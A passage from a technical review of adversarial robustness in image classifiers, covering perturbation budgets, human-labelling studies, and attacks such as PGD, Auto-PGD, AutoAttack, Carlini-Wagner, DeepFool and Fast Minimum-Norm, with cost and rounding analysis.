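The distance between any two images of different classes must exceed twice the budget, or the allowed changes around them could overlap. All four datasets meet this condition once a handful of duplicate or very noisy images are left out. MNIST would also meet it at its usual budget of 0.3, but not at 0.4, and CIFAR-10 would meet it up to about 27/255.

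Yang and colleagues prove that this kind of separation makes perfect robustness possible. Suppose any two possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. A cat image moved by less than r is still less than r from the cats and more than 2r − r = r from every other class, so its label stays "cat". They also show that ordinary networks can represent such a classifier. A network they trained on the test images themselves reached 99.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.031. This proves that such a network exists, but not that it can be learned without the test images.

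These distances may depend less on class than they seem to. When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distance fell from 0.212 to 0.125, but the average distance from a training image to its nearest differently labelled neighbour barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. The average therefore mostly reflects how far apart any two photographs are. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) objects that separation measures only the distance to other classes. An image can be far from every other class but even farther from the rest of its own, so its nearest neighbour gives the wrong label.

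A more basic limit is that these are distances between existing photographs. An attacker can draw a picture that is in no dataset.

### Changes that alter the true label

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to alter images within the budget so that people would read them as a different digit. For each of 100 random MNIST test digits, a program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to guide changes to the test digit within the budget. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as altering the label if at least 70% of the raters agreed on the same new digit.

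| l-infinity budget | Labels altered by the program | Labels altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Even at the standard epsilon of 0.3, a perturbation can turn about a fifth or more of the digits into a different digit. A network that classified images as people do would change its answer on those, and the benchmark would count each change as an error. Its robust accuracy on these 100 digits could be at most 79%. Mądry and colleagues reported over 89% for their MNIST network. If that figure is roughly accurate, part of it comes from perturbed images that the network gives the original label but people would read as a different digit.

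On the digits that people labeled differently after changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the human raters 33% of the time, while a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of that size never did. Another model was proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under every change up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the raters on only 63%. On the digits edited by hand, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the original label is still correct, which isn't true for many of these images.

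Tramèr and colleagues define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that would make people assign input x to a different class. A network that is robust on x beyond ε*(x) must misclassify some altered versions of x. If epsilon is smaller than ε*(x), the network may still fail on larger changes that people would consider harmless. Since ε*(x) varies between inputs, no single epsilon avoids both problems, and no simple norm does either. They also prove that a distance measure that always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because it could be used to label any image by its nearest neighbour.

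Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, argues for l-infinity because under the other common norms, an image can be closer to a different digit than to a noisy copy of itself. In one of the examples, a 7 and a 9 are 3.21 apart in l2 and 0.996 apart in l-infinity. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 produces an l2 change of 8.4, so an l2 budget large enough to allow this noise would also allow an attacker to turn the 7 into the 9. An l-infinity budget of 0.3 allows the same noise but not the full change to the 9. However, an attacker could still use that budget to draw a faint 9 that people can read.

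For photographs, the early evidence concerns budgets above the usual ones. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple at an l2 distance of 19, which is six times the usual 3.0. Sharif and colleagues ran online tests with 399 people, who saw either untouched images, images attacked to fool a network, or images changed to fool people as well. The share of correct labels was:

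| Change | Untouched | Made to fool the network | Made to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In both CIFAR-10 rows, the two kinds of altered image have the same norm, so the pattern of the change matters a great deal to people. But an l-infinity budget of 0.1 is over three times 8/255, and an l2 budget of 6 is twelve times the benchmark's 0.5. Sharif and colleagues concede that fooling people may be impossible at lower budgets.

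### Attacked images at 8/255

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. They had trained a network with 73.71% robust accuracy at that budget, the record at the time, and took the 2,629 attacked test images it misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled each image and rated their confidence as high or low. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence.

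By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, often because the attack had added something that looked like that class. The others showed no clear object, so it makes little sense to call any answer an error. The remaining 1,902 images, or 72%, were genuine mistakes by the network. So at 8/255, the usual argument fails for more than a quarter of the recorded errors. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

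These results are compatible with the 99.99% that Yang and colleagues reached on nearly the same budget. Perfect robust accuracy is possible at this budget, but it isn't quite the right goal, because a network that kept the original label under every change up to 8/255 would, according to most of the raters, be wrong about the images that had come to look like another class.

Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that people would score only about 90% on the benchmark. This estimate assumes that people would correctly label every image the network got right. People labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, but the team's figures imply that they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The team's scaling laws, which predict robust accuracy from the size of the network and the amount and quality of training data,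 also level off near 90%. The agreement between the two figures could be partly luck, because there were only three raters, all from the team, and the attacks targeted a single network. The choice of network may also matter, because earlier research cited in the paper found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily.

Networks are well below such a ceiling. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a multi-step attack in 2017. The record was 71.07% in 2023, and the best model in Bunzel's 2026 report reaches 75.28%. If about 7% of test images can become invalid, as in the 2024 study, that model still has about 17 percentage points of real errors.

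### Training at one budget and testing at another

Developers who train a network against attacks also have to choose an epsilon. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, under three conditions: without attacks, with attacks at an l-infinity epsilon of 0.1, and with attacks at 0.2. Durgule then attacked each network using 20 gradient steps from three random starting points.

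| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The network trained at 0.1 loses nearly all its robustness when the budget doubles. The one trained at 0.2 stays robust at both budgets and is more robust than the other network even at 0.1, though its clean accuracy is 1.6 points lower. Durgule chose when to stop training by clean accuracy, which may have reduced the 0.1 network's robustness, and the study covers one small design on one easy dataset, so the results don't justify always training at the larger budget.

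A test at an epsilon of 0.1 alone would have shown two similar networks, because their robust accuracies are close at 0.1 but differ by almost 60 points at 0.2. Their average losses under attack at 0.1 differ by only 0.052, so the losses aren't misleading at that epsilon. Durgule finds the contrast between the small loss gap and the large accuracy gap telling, but this compares losses at 0.1 with accuracies at 0.2.

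Robustness collapses in the same way on MNIST, where Tramèr and colleagues note that a network trained at an epsilon of 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4. However, the tendency to keep the same label persists beyond the training epsilon. They found that a network trained at 0.2 was more likely than an undefended one to keep the old label on digits that perturbations of 0.3 or more had turned into different digits.

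### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training lowers the clean accuracy of Durgule's networks by 5.6 and 7.2 points. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary networks have a clean accuracy close to 100%. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network reached 87.3%, while Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network reached 93.68% and was far more robust.

Researchers disagree about whether making a classifier robust must reduce its accuracy. Earlier theoretical work constructed an artificial data distribution on which any highly accurate classifier has low robust accuracy, and suggested that real tasks may be similar. Yang and colleagues argue that real classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and they attribute the loss of accuracy to the training methods. The robust networks they tested did much better on training images than on test images. Dropout, which switches off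 random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on particular details, narrowed this gap for two of the methods. The improvement on CIFAR-10 since 2017 also suggests that much of the loss was avoidable.

Their argument assumes that no perturbation within the budget changes an image's correct label. When the budget is large enough to allow such changes, a robust network has to misclassify the images whose labels changed. Clean accuracy doesn't measure these errors, because the clean test set contains none of those images.

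### When one-step training fails

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation per iteration as ordinary training. Training against a single FGSM step takes much less and can work well at small values of epsilon, but it may fail abruptly at larger ones. In this failure, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting, accuracy against multi-step attacks drops to almost zero within a short stretch of training, while accuracy against FGSM stays high or even rises.

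A network trained with FGSM can withstand FGSM at the full budget and still fail against an attack that takes smaller steps. Suppose the correct class leads by a margin of 1 on the clean image, trails by 1 after a move of 4/255 in the FGSM direction, and leads by 1 again at 8/255. FGSM training at 8/255 always moves the full distance, so it only tests a point the network already classifies correctly and misses the error at 4/255. An attack with smaller steps can stop there. A larger budget leaves more room for such a dip in the margin, because the gradient at the clean image is a less reliable guide to the loss farther away.

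A low error rate against FGSM is therefore weak evidence that a network trained on FGSM is robust. Developers can detect the failure by running a multi-step attack on held-out images during training, and can then return to a version of the network from before the drop.

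## How attacks are fitted to a budget

A multi-step attack can solve either of two problems. A fixed-budget attack takes epsilon as given and looks for the change that raises the loss most:

maximize J(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that makes the network err:

minimize ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y

In both cases x + δ must be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

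A minimum-norm result shows whether the attack succeeds at any given epsilon, because an image that can be broken at one distance can also be broken with any larger budget. For this reason, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues prefer minimum-norm attacks for evaluating models in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021). A fixed-budget attack shows only whether it succeeds at one epsilon, so finding the threshold requires a search over several values.

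### A search over epsilon by hand

In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2025) ran a binary search over epsilon for each image. They started with the interval from 0 to 32/255 and attacked at the midpoint. They kept the lower half of the interval if the attack succeeded and the upper half if it failed.

Here is the same search on the toy classifier, where B needs to gain 0.5 to catch A and the best change within a budget ε raises B's logit by 10ε:

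| Round | Interval | Budget tried | Rise in B's logit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 32/255 | 16/255 | 0.627 | success |
| 2 | 0 to 16/255 | 8/255 | 0.314 | failure |
| 3 | 8/255 to 16/255 | 12/255 | 0.471 | failure |
| 4 | 12/255 to 16/255 | 14/255 | 0.549 | success |
| 5 | 12/255 to 14/255 | 13/255 | 0.510 | success |

The threshold lies between 12/255 and 13/255. Its exact value is 0.05, or 12.75/255. Each round of the search runs the full attack and halves the interval, so five rounds narrow a range of 32 brightness levels to one level, and four more would narrow it to a sixteenth of a level.

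The search relies on an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeding at every larger one. This holds for the toy classifier, where the attack solves its problem exactly. Real attacks sometimes fail at 16/255 on an image where they could have succeeded at 8/255. The search then tests only budgets above 16/255, so the threshold it reports is too high.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used for both training and testing. For an l-infinity budget, its update is

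xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. The attack runs as follows:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to each value of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move each value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any value is now more than ε from its original, move it back to exactly ε away.
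4. Clip any value below 0 or above 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, while PGD recomputes it after every step and so can change direction when the initial direction no longer increases the loss as expected. PGD without the random start is called the basic iterative method.

Suppose an attack has a budget of 8 brightness levels and a step size of 2, and a value is 100 in the original image. If the random start puts it at 95 and the gradient is positive every time, the first six steps take it to 97, 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The seventh step takes it to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. A value that is 250 in the original image could go up to 258 under the budget, but clipping stops it at 255, so the attacker can use only 5 of the 8 levels in that direction. Clipping can only move a value towards its original,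 so it can't make the change exceed the budget.

For an l2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself instead of its signs. If the change is then longer than the budget, the projection scales every entry down by the same factor. With a budget of 0.5 and a change of length 0.8, that factor is 0.625.

PGD starts from a random point, so running it again can give a different result. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

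### Step size, number of steps and epsilon

N steps of size α can move a value by at most N·α. Starting from the original image, the attack can reach the edge of the budget only if N·α is at least ε. After a random start, a value may begin at the wrong edge, so crossing the whole budget takes N·α of at least 2ε. These are the settings that Mądry and colleagues used:

| Setting | Steps × step size | ε | 2ε |
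|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, training | 7 × 2/255 = 14/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| CIFAR-10, strongest test | 20 × 2/255 = 40/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |

The first two settings don't allow enough total movement to cover the full range of 2ε. On MNIST, a pixel's perturbation that starts at −0.3 can get no further than +0.1. The adversarially trained MNIST network's accuracy under attack was 93.2% with 40 steps and 91.8% with 100. With 20 random starts per image, those figures fell to 90.4% and 89.3% respectively. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. Longer runs can reach more of the budget, but they also correct their direction more often, and these figures don't separate the two effects.

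Too few steps can make a model look robust at large budgets. Suppose a researcher runs 10 steps of 1/255 from the original image at budgets of 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. No pixel value can move by more than 10/255, so the projection never acts in the last two runs, and both produce the same images. At 16/255, the attack leaves at least 6/255 of the budget unused at every pixel value. Measured robustness therefore stays flat from 10/255 onwards, although the network's actual robustness may keep falling.

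A fixed step size can be too small for a larger budget, and a random start makes this harder to notice without fixing it. If an attack takes ten steps of one level (1/255) and they all point the same way, a pixel value ends up on average 6.9 levels in the useful direction at a budget of 8/255, and only 8.4 levels at 16/255. It's safer to make the step size proportional to epsilon. For example, twenty steps of ε/4 can cover a distance of 5ε at any budget.

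Steps can also be too large. A step of 2ε moves a value from anywhere in the budget to or past an edge, and the projection then puts it on that edge. Unless clipping limits the change or a gradient is zero, the attack tests only points where every value has moved by the full ε, so, like FGSM, it misses errors closer to the original image.

### Auto-PGD

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size automatically instead of keeping it fixed. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, so it can cross the whole budget in one step, and halves the step size when progress slows. The user sets only the number of iterations.

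The attack checks its progress at fixed points in the run. With 100 iterations, these come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack didn't halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

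After halving its step size, the attack restarts from the point with the highest loss so far. At a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16 pixel levels, and seven halvings in a row would reduce it to an eighth of a level. The attack explores the allowed perturbations in the long first stretch of steps and uses the shorter later stretches to refine the best point found.

APGD also uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous move. If z is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach, the new point is

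xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75 (z − xₜ) + 0.25 (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness. The six versions used fixed step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, each with and without momentum. With the usual cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The PGD version that was most often the best of the six used momentum and steps of ε/4. It left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, compared with 54.00% for APGD.

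Changing the loss made a bigger difference. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class. For the toy classifier's input, this is −(2.0 − 1.5) / (2.0 − 0), or −0.25. If a developer multiplied all the logits by 1,000, no prediction would change and the DLR would still be −0.25. The cross-entropy gradient, however, would become so small that the computer would normally round it to zero, which is a simple case of gradient masking. With DLR, the average robust accuracy fell to 50.47% for the fixed version and 48.53% for APGD. So the automatic step size was worth one or two points, and the new loss four to six.

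### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein then combined four attacks into AutoAttack, with the same settings for every model:

| Attack | How it searches | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | raises the loss within the budget | 100 iterations |
| APGD, targeted DLR | pushes towards one wrong class at a time | 9 classes × 100 iterations |
| FAB, targeted | looks for the smallest change | 9 classes × 100 iterations |
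| Square Attack | tries random changes, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

The targeted runs only guide the search. An attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, and it is enough for one of the four attacks to succeed.

Combining attacks can fool a network on more images than any single attack does, because different attacks succeed on different images. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 79.28% accuracy against FAB, 39.99% against APGD with cross-entropy, 32.34% against targeted APGD and 20.44% against Square Attack, but 18.50% against all four together. Another defence kept 89.48% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy and 0% against the targeted version.

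Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose predictions involve no randomness. Measured robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 for 8, so the conjecture about PGD does not hold for defences in general. It was closer to true for the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained, where AutoAttack lowered the published figures by 1.1 points on MNIST and 3.0 on CIFAR-10.

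AutoAttack, which remains popular, does not report the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image, so plotting accuracy against epsilon requires a separate run at each budget. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes such runs at several l-infinity budgets on 1,024 images per model.

### The Carlini-Wagner penalty

Minimum-norm attacks have to make the change small and cause an error at the same time. Carlini and Wagner put both aims into one formula:

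minimize ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

Here ‖δ‖ is the l2 length of the change δ. The function f is how far the score of the attacker's target class is below the highest class score, and it is zero once the target class reaches that score. The constant c sets the weight of this error relative to the size of the change.

Suppose the attacker of the toy classifier wants class B, whose weights are (4, −4, 1, −1). As long as B trails, the best change is c/2 times these weights. Their squares add up to 34, so the change raises B's logit by 17c. With c = 0.02, B gains 0.34 and the attack fails. B gains the 0.5 it needs at c = 0.0294, where the change has an l2 length of 0.5/√34, or 0.086. A larger c gives the same solution, because f is already zero and a longer change would only add to the first term.

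On a real network, a large c makes the attack worse, because the first steps then move toward the error without limiting the size of the change. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but found larger changes than necessary. They therefore look for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimization steps in each. Because they search over c rather than epsilon, the size of the change is a result of the attack and is not set in advance.

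An attacker can keep the image valid without clipping by writing each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, each pixel value stays between 0 and 1.

The l-infinity norm needs a different penalty because it depends only on the largest change. An optimizer that penalizes the norm directly reduces that change while another grows past it, and then switches back. Carlini and Wagner penalize every change by the amount it exceeds a threshold τ. They start with τ at 1 and multiply it by 0.9 each time the attack succeeds with all changes below τ. Lowering τ from 1 to below 8/255 takes 33 such reductions.

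### DeepFool's linear steps

DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear near the current point. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, give its estimate of the distance to a wrong class k, which is

(z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖

The numerator is the margin, and the denominator measures how fast the margin can shrink. The denominator is an l2 length for l2 distances and a sum of absolute values for l-infinity distances. The toy threshold used l-infinity distance, so it was 0.5 divided by 10.

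The attack computes this distance for every wrong class, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. At the toy input, the l2 distance is 0.5/√34 = 0.086 to B and 2.0/10 = 0.2 to C, so DeepFool moves towards B by adding (0.059, −0.059, 0.015, −0.015). One step is enough because the toy classifier is linear.

On neural networks the estimate is only approximate, and DeepFool stops at the first error it finds. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on CIFAR-10, DeepFool's changes had an average l2 length of 0.85, compared with 0.17 for their own attack run against every wrong class. On MNIST the figures were 2.11 and 1.36. DeepFool also needs the gradient of every class's logit at each step, which means ten gradients on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. Sheatsley and colleagues think researchers have largely overlooked how much computation this takes.

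FAB, the third attack in AutoAttack, also uses linear approximations, but its steps are biased towards the original image. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) adds random restarts at half the distance of the best error so far, to look for a smaller change in that region. The version in AutoAttack considers one wrong class at a time, so the computation per step does not grow with the number of classes.

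### Fast Minimum-Norm and its successors

Pintor and colleagues' Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) combines PGD's simple steps with a budget that changes during the run. Before each step, it sets a new radius ε according to what it has found:

| Situation | New radius |
|---|---|
| No error found yet | current distance + margin / gradient norm |
| Current point is an error | old radius × (1 − γ), or the best distance so far if that is smaller |
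| Current point is not an error, but an earlier one was | old radius × (1 + γ) |

The attack then takes a gradient step, projects the result to within the new radius and clips it. The first rule uses the same linear estimate as DeepFool. It gives 0 + 0.5/10 = 0.05 straight away on the toy classifier.

The other two rules matter when the estimate is off. Suppose the attack has found an error on the toy input at a radius of 0.056, γ is 0.05, and each step finds an error whenever one exists within the radius. The radius shrinks to 0.0532 and then 0.0505, both successes. At 0.0480 the attack fails, so the radius grows to 0.0504 and the attack succeeds again. With γ fixed, it would keep jumping back and forth across the threshold. FMN therefore reduces γ over K steps from a starting value γ₀ to a final value γ_K:

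γₖ = γ_K + ½ (γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K))

As the jumps get smaller, the radius settles. On a real network, it may settle at an error that is the closest in its neighbourhood but not the closest overall. Pintor and colleagues gave each attack at least 1,000 forward passes on four MNIST and three CIFAR-10 models. They report that FMN generally found changes as small as or smaller than those from earlier attacks in l0, l1 and l-infinity, and about matched the best of them in l2.

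HO-FMN, Mura and colleagues' version of FMN, tunes the attack to each model. It tries different losses, optimizers and step-size schedules to find the settings that give the smallest median perturbation. At the benchmark budgets, it found more errors than APGD on seven of nine CIFAR-10 models and on all three ImageNet models. The comparison somewhat favours HO-FMN, because Mura and colleagues tuned it to each model and ran APGD without restarts.

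Mura and colleagues also timed the two ways of finding a threshold. One HO-FMN run took about 5 seconds, while the five-round search with APGD took about 20 and still found larger changes. The 5 seconds exclude tuning, which took an average of 263 seconds for each combination of loss, optimizer and schedule. That is reasonable for a thorough study of one model but a long time for a quick check.

APGD now has a minimum-norm version. Scionis and colleagues built it in 2026 because APGD was already one of the best attacks in l1 and l-infinity. The new version keeps APGD's steps and checkpoints but adjusts the radius as FMN does, starting from the linear estimate. The step size is proportional to the radius, so it stays suited to the budget throughout the run. At checkpoints where APGD would return to the point with the highest loss, this version returns to the best adversarial example found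 so far.

The evidence for the new version's strength is indirect but fairly good. Scionis and colleagues' greedy procedure divided 4,000 queries among the available attacks for each norm, and it gave the new version 3,200 in l-infinity, 2,900 in l1 and 1,600 in l2. The other 800 in l-infinity went to FMN, because the older attack still found some errors more efficiently.

### What the attacks cost

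A gradient step normally takes two queries, one forward and one backward pass. This gives the following approximate costs per image:

| Attack | Queries |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 40 |
| APGD, 100 iterations | 200 |
| Five-round search with APGD, 100 iterations per round | 1,000 |
| FMN or minimum-norm APGD, 500 steps | 1,000 |
| AutoAttack at one budget | 200 to 9,700 |
| AutoAttack at ten budgets | 2,000 to 97,000 |
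| Carlini-Wagner in l2, 20 rounds of 10,000 steps | 400,000 |

AutoAttack uses at most 200 queries on an image if its first attack succeeds. An image that withstands all four attacks takes 9,700 queries: 200 for the first attack, 1,800 for targeted APGD, 2,700 for FAB, which needs three passes per iteration, and 5,000 for Square Attack. The average number of queries for a model therefore depends mostly on how many images withstand every attack. Scionis and colleagues measured 7,566 queries per image for a model with 77.1% robust accuracy in l2, and the images that withstood every attack account for about 7,480 of those (77.1% of 9,700).

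The Carlini-Wagner figure is generous, since the optimizer usually came within 5% of its best result in the first 1,000 steps of a round. Carlini and Wagner report that their l2 and l-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though none took more than a few minutes per image.

### Rounding to whole brightness levels

All these attacks treat brightness as continuous, so an attacker who has to supply an ordinary image file must round the result to whole brightness levels.

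Rounding pixel values to the nearest level can't push a perturbation past a budget of 8/255, because that budget is a whole number of levels. Rounding can exceed a budget that isn't. For example, some CIFAR-10 papers use an epsilon of 0.031 in place of 8/255. That is 7.9 levels, so a value that has moved the full distance rounds to 8 and exceeds the budget. An attacker who keeps the saved file within the limit can use only 7 levels.

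A budget below 1/255 allows no change to a saved file. Changes of less than half a level disappear in rounding, and larger ones become a whole level, which exceeds the budget. The l-infinity robustness curve for saved files can therefore drop only at whole levels. If the toy classifier's features were stored this way, a change of 12 levels would raise B's logit by 0.471 and fail, so the smallest successful change would be 13 levels rather than 12.75.

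Rounding matters more when an attack's changes are very small. Carlini and Wagner found that it rarely affects FGSM at an epsilon of 0.1, which is 25 levels. The changes made by their own l2 attack on CIFAR-10 had an average l2 length of 0.17, or about 0.8 of a level per value if spread evenly over the image. Rounding errors spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 of a level would have an l2 length of about 0.06, more than a third of the length of the change. When rounding undid an attack, Carlini and Wagner adjusted one pixel value at a time until the network erred again, which always worked.

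On ImageNet, their untargeted l-infinity changes averaged 0.004, which is about one level. In a saved file, an attacker with that budget can only lower each value by one level, raise it by one level or leave it alone.

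## Why a larger budget sometimes yields fewer errors

Every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so a network can't become more robust as epsilon grows. Measured robustness curves sometimes rise anyway because the attack misses errors that exist at the larger budget. It can miss them for several different reasons.

### Overshooting in one step

FGSM tests only the point at the full distance ε, so it misses any error that lies partway.

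*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, at epsilons from 1 to 40 brightness levels. It compared FGSM with two iterative versions, one of them with momentum. The iterative versions moved one level per step, so they took more steps at larger budgets. They soon reached 100% success, while FGSM's success rate fell at large budgets. The paper attributes this fall to FGSM's assumption that the boundary between classes is flat, which is a poor assumption far from the original image.

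They also showed the altered images to ResNet-152, a network that had played no part in making them. There the success of all three attacks grew roughly in proportion to epsilon, fastest for the momentum version. At an epsilon of 16 levels, the success rates were:

| Attack, computed on Inception v3 | On Inception v3 | On ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 25.3% |
| Iterated FGSM | 100% | 16.2% |
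| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 100% | 35.6% |

At large budgets, a longer FGSM step fooled Inception v3 less often and ResNet-152 more often. One likely reason is that FGSM's advantage on Inception v3 depends on that network's local gradient and shrinks as the step gets longer, while the general damage to the image keeps growing.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found a smaller reversal on an undefended Inception v3. They changed each image in one step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, and counted any wrong label as an error. Accuracy fell from 78.4% on clean images to 27.2% at both 4 and 8 levels, then rose to 29.5% at 16. With 50,000 test images, a rise of 2.3 points is too large to be chance. Under ordinary FGSM, accuracy on a similar network was still falling at 16 levels, so the turning point depends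 on the direction of the step.

### Into a wrong class and out again

An image that FGSM causes to be misclassified at one budget can be classified correctly at a larger one only if its straight path enters a wrong class and then returns to the right one. This can't happen with a linear classifier. The inputs for which class A scores higher than class B all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the same is true for A and C. A's region is the overlap of these two sides, so a straight line that leaves it never re-enters. Neural networks have bent boundaries, so a straight line can leave a class's region and re-enter it.

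Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, observed that some misclassified MNIST digits return to their correct label as epsilon grows. Roos trained 30 small networks, took 1,000 correctly classified digits for each, computed the FGSM direction once per digit and increased epsilon from 0 to 1. The smallest epsilon that caused an error was most often near 0.2, and it was below 0.4 for more than 80% of the digits. At an epsilon of 1, the networks' accuracy was close to zero but not necessarily zero, because some digits had returned to their correct label.

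A larger budget lowers the success rate only if more images return to the correct class than become new errors. For example, if an attack fools the network on 70 of 100 images and a larger budget adds four errors but loses six, the success rate drops to 68%. An attacker who kept the earlier successful images would have 74%. In Roos's tests, the new errors outnumbered the lost ones overall. A simple remedy is to test several distances along the same line, as Roos did. This takes extra forward passes but no extra gradients.

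A targeted attack can also overshoot into a third class, so its step may succeed only within a limited window of epsilons.

### Label leaking

One-step adversarial training can produce a stranger result, in which a network does better on attacked images than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on one-step attacks and tested each network with the attack used in its training:

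| Attack in training and testing | Clean | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, using the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

They call the effect in the first row label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and its single step makes a simple, predictable pattern from which the network can learn to infer the label. By their definition, an image leaks its label if the network classifies it correctly when the attack used the true label but misclassifies it when the attack didn't. The effect disappeared when they built the images without the true label, and when they used an iterative attack, whose patterns are more varied.

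Label leaking explains how accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy, which overshoot alone can't easily explain. It may also explain why accuracy rises as epsilon grows from 2 to 8 levels, since a stronger pattern is easier to recognize. On an MNIST network trained with FGSM, Kurakin and colleagues found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. The attack caused far more errors than that, so nobody had noticed the leak.

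The explanation is not settled. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect when the attack doesn't use the true label, and argues that it is a natural result of adversarial training. After one-step training, the error surfaces around a clean image and its FGSM version become nearly uncorrelated, or even slightly negatively correlated at small epsilons. A step that raises the loss at first could therefore end up lowering it. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found that starting each training attack from a random point prevents the leak. This fits either explanation, because a random start makes the pattern less predictable and also varies where the gradient is measured.

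Whichever account is right, the high accuracy is weak evidence of robustness. A network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on images perturbed by one step towards the least likely class kept about 74% accuracy against that attack at an epsilon of 8 levels. Against an iterated version, its accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network.

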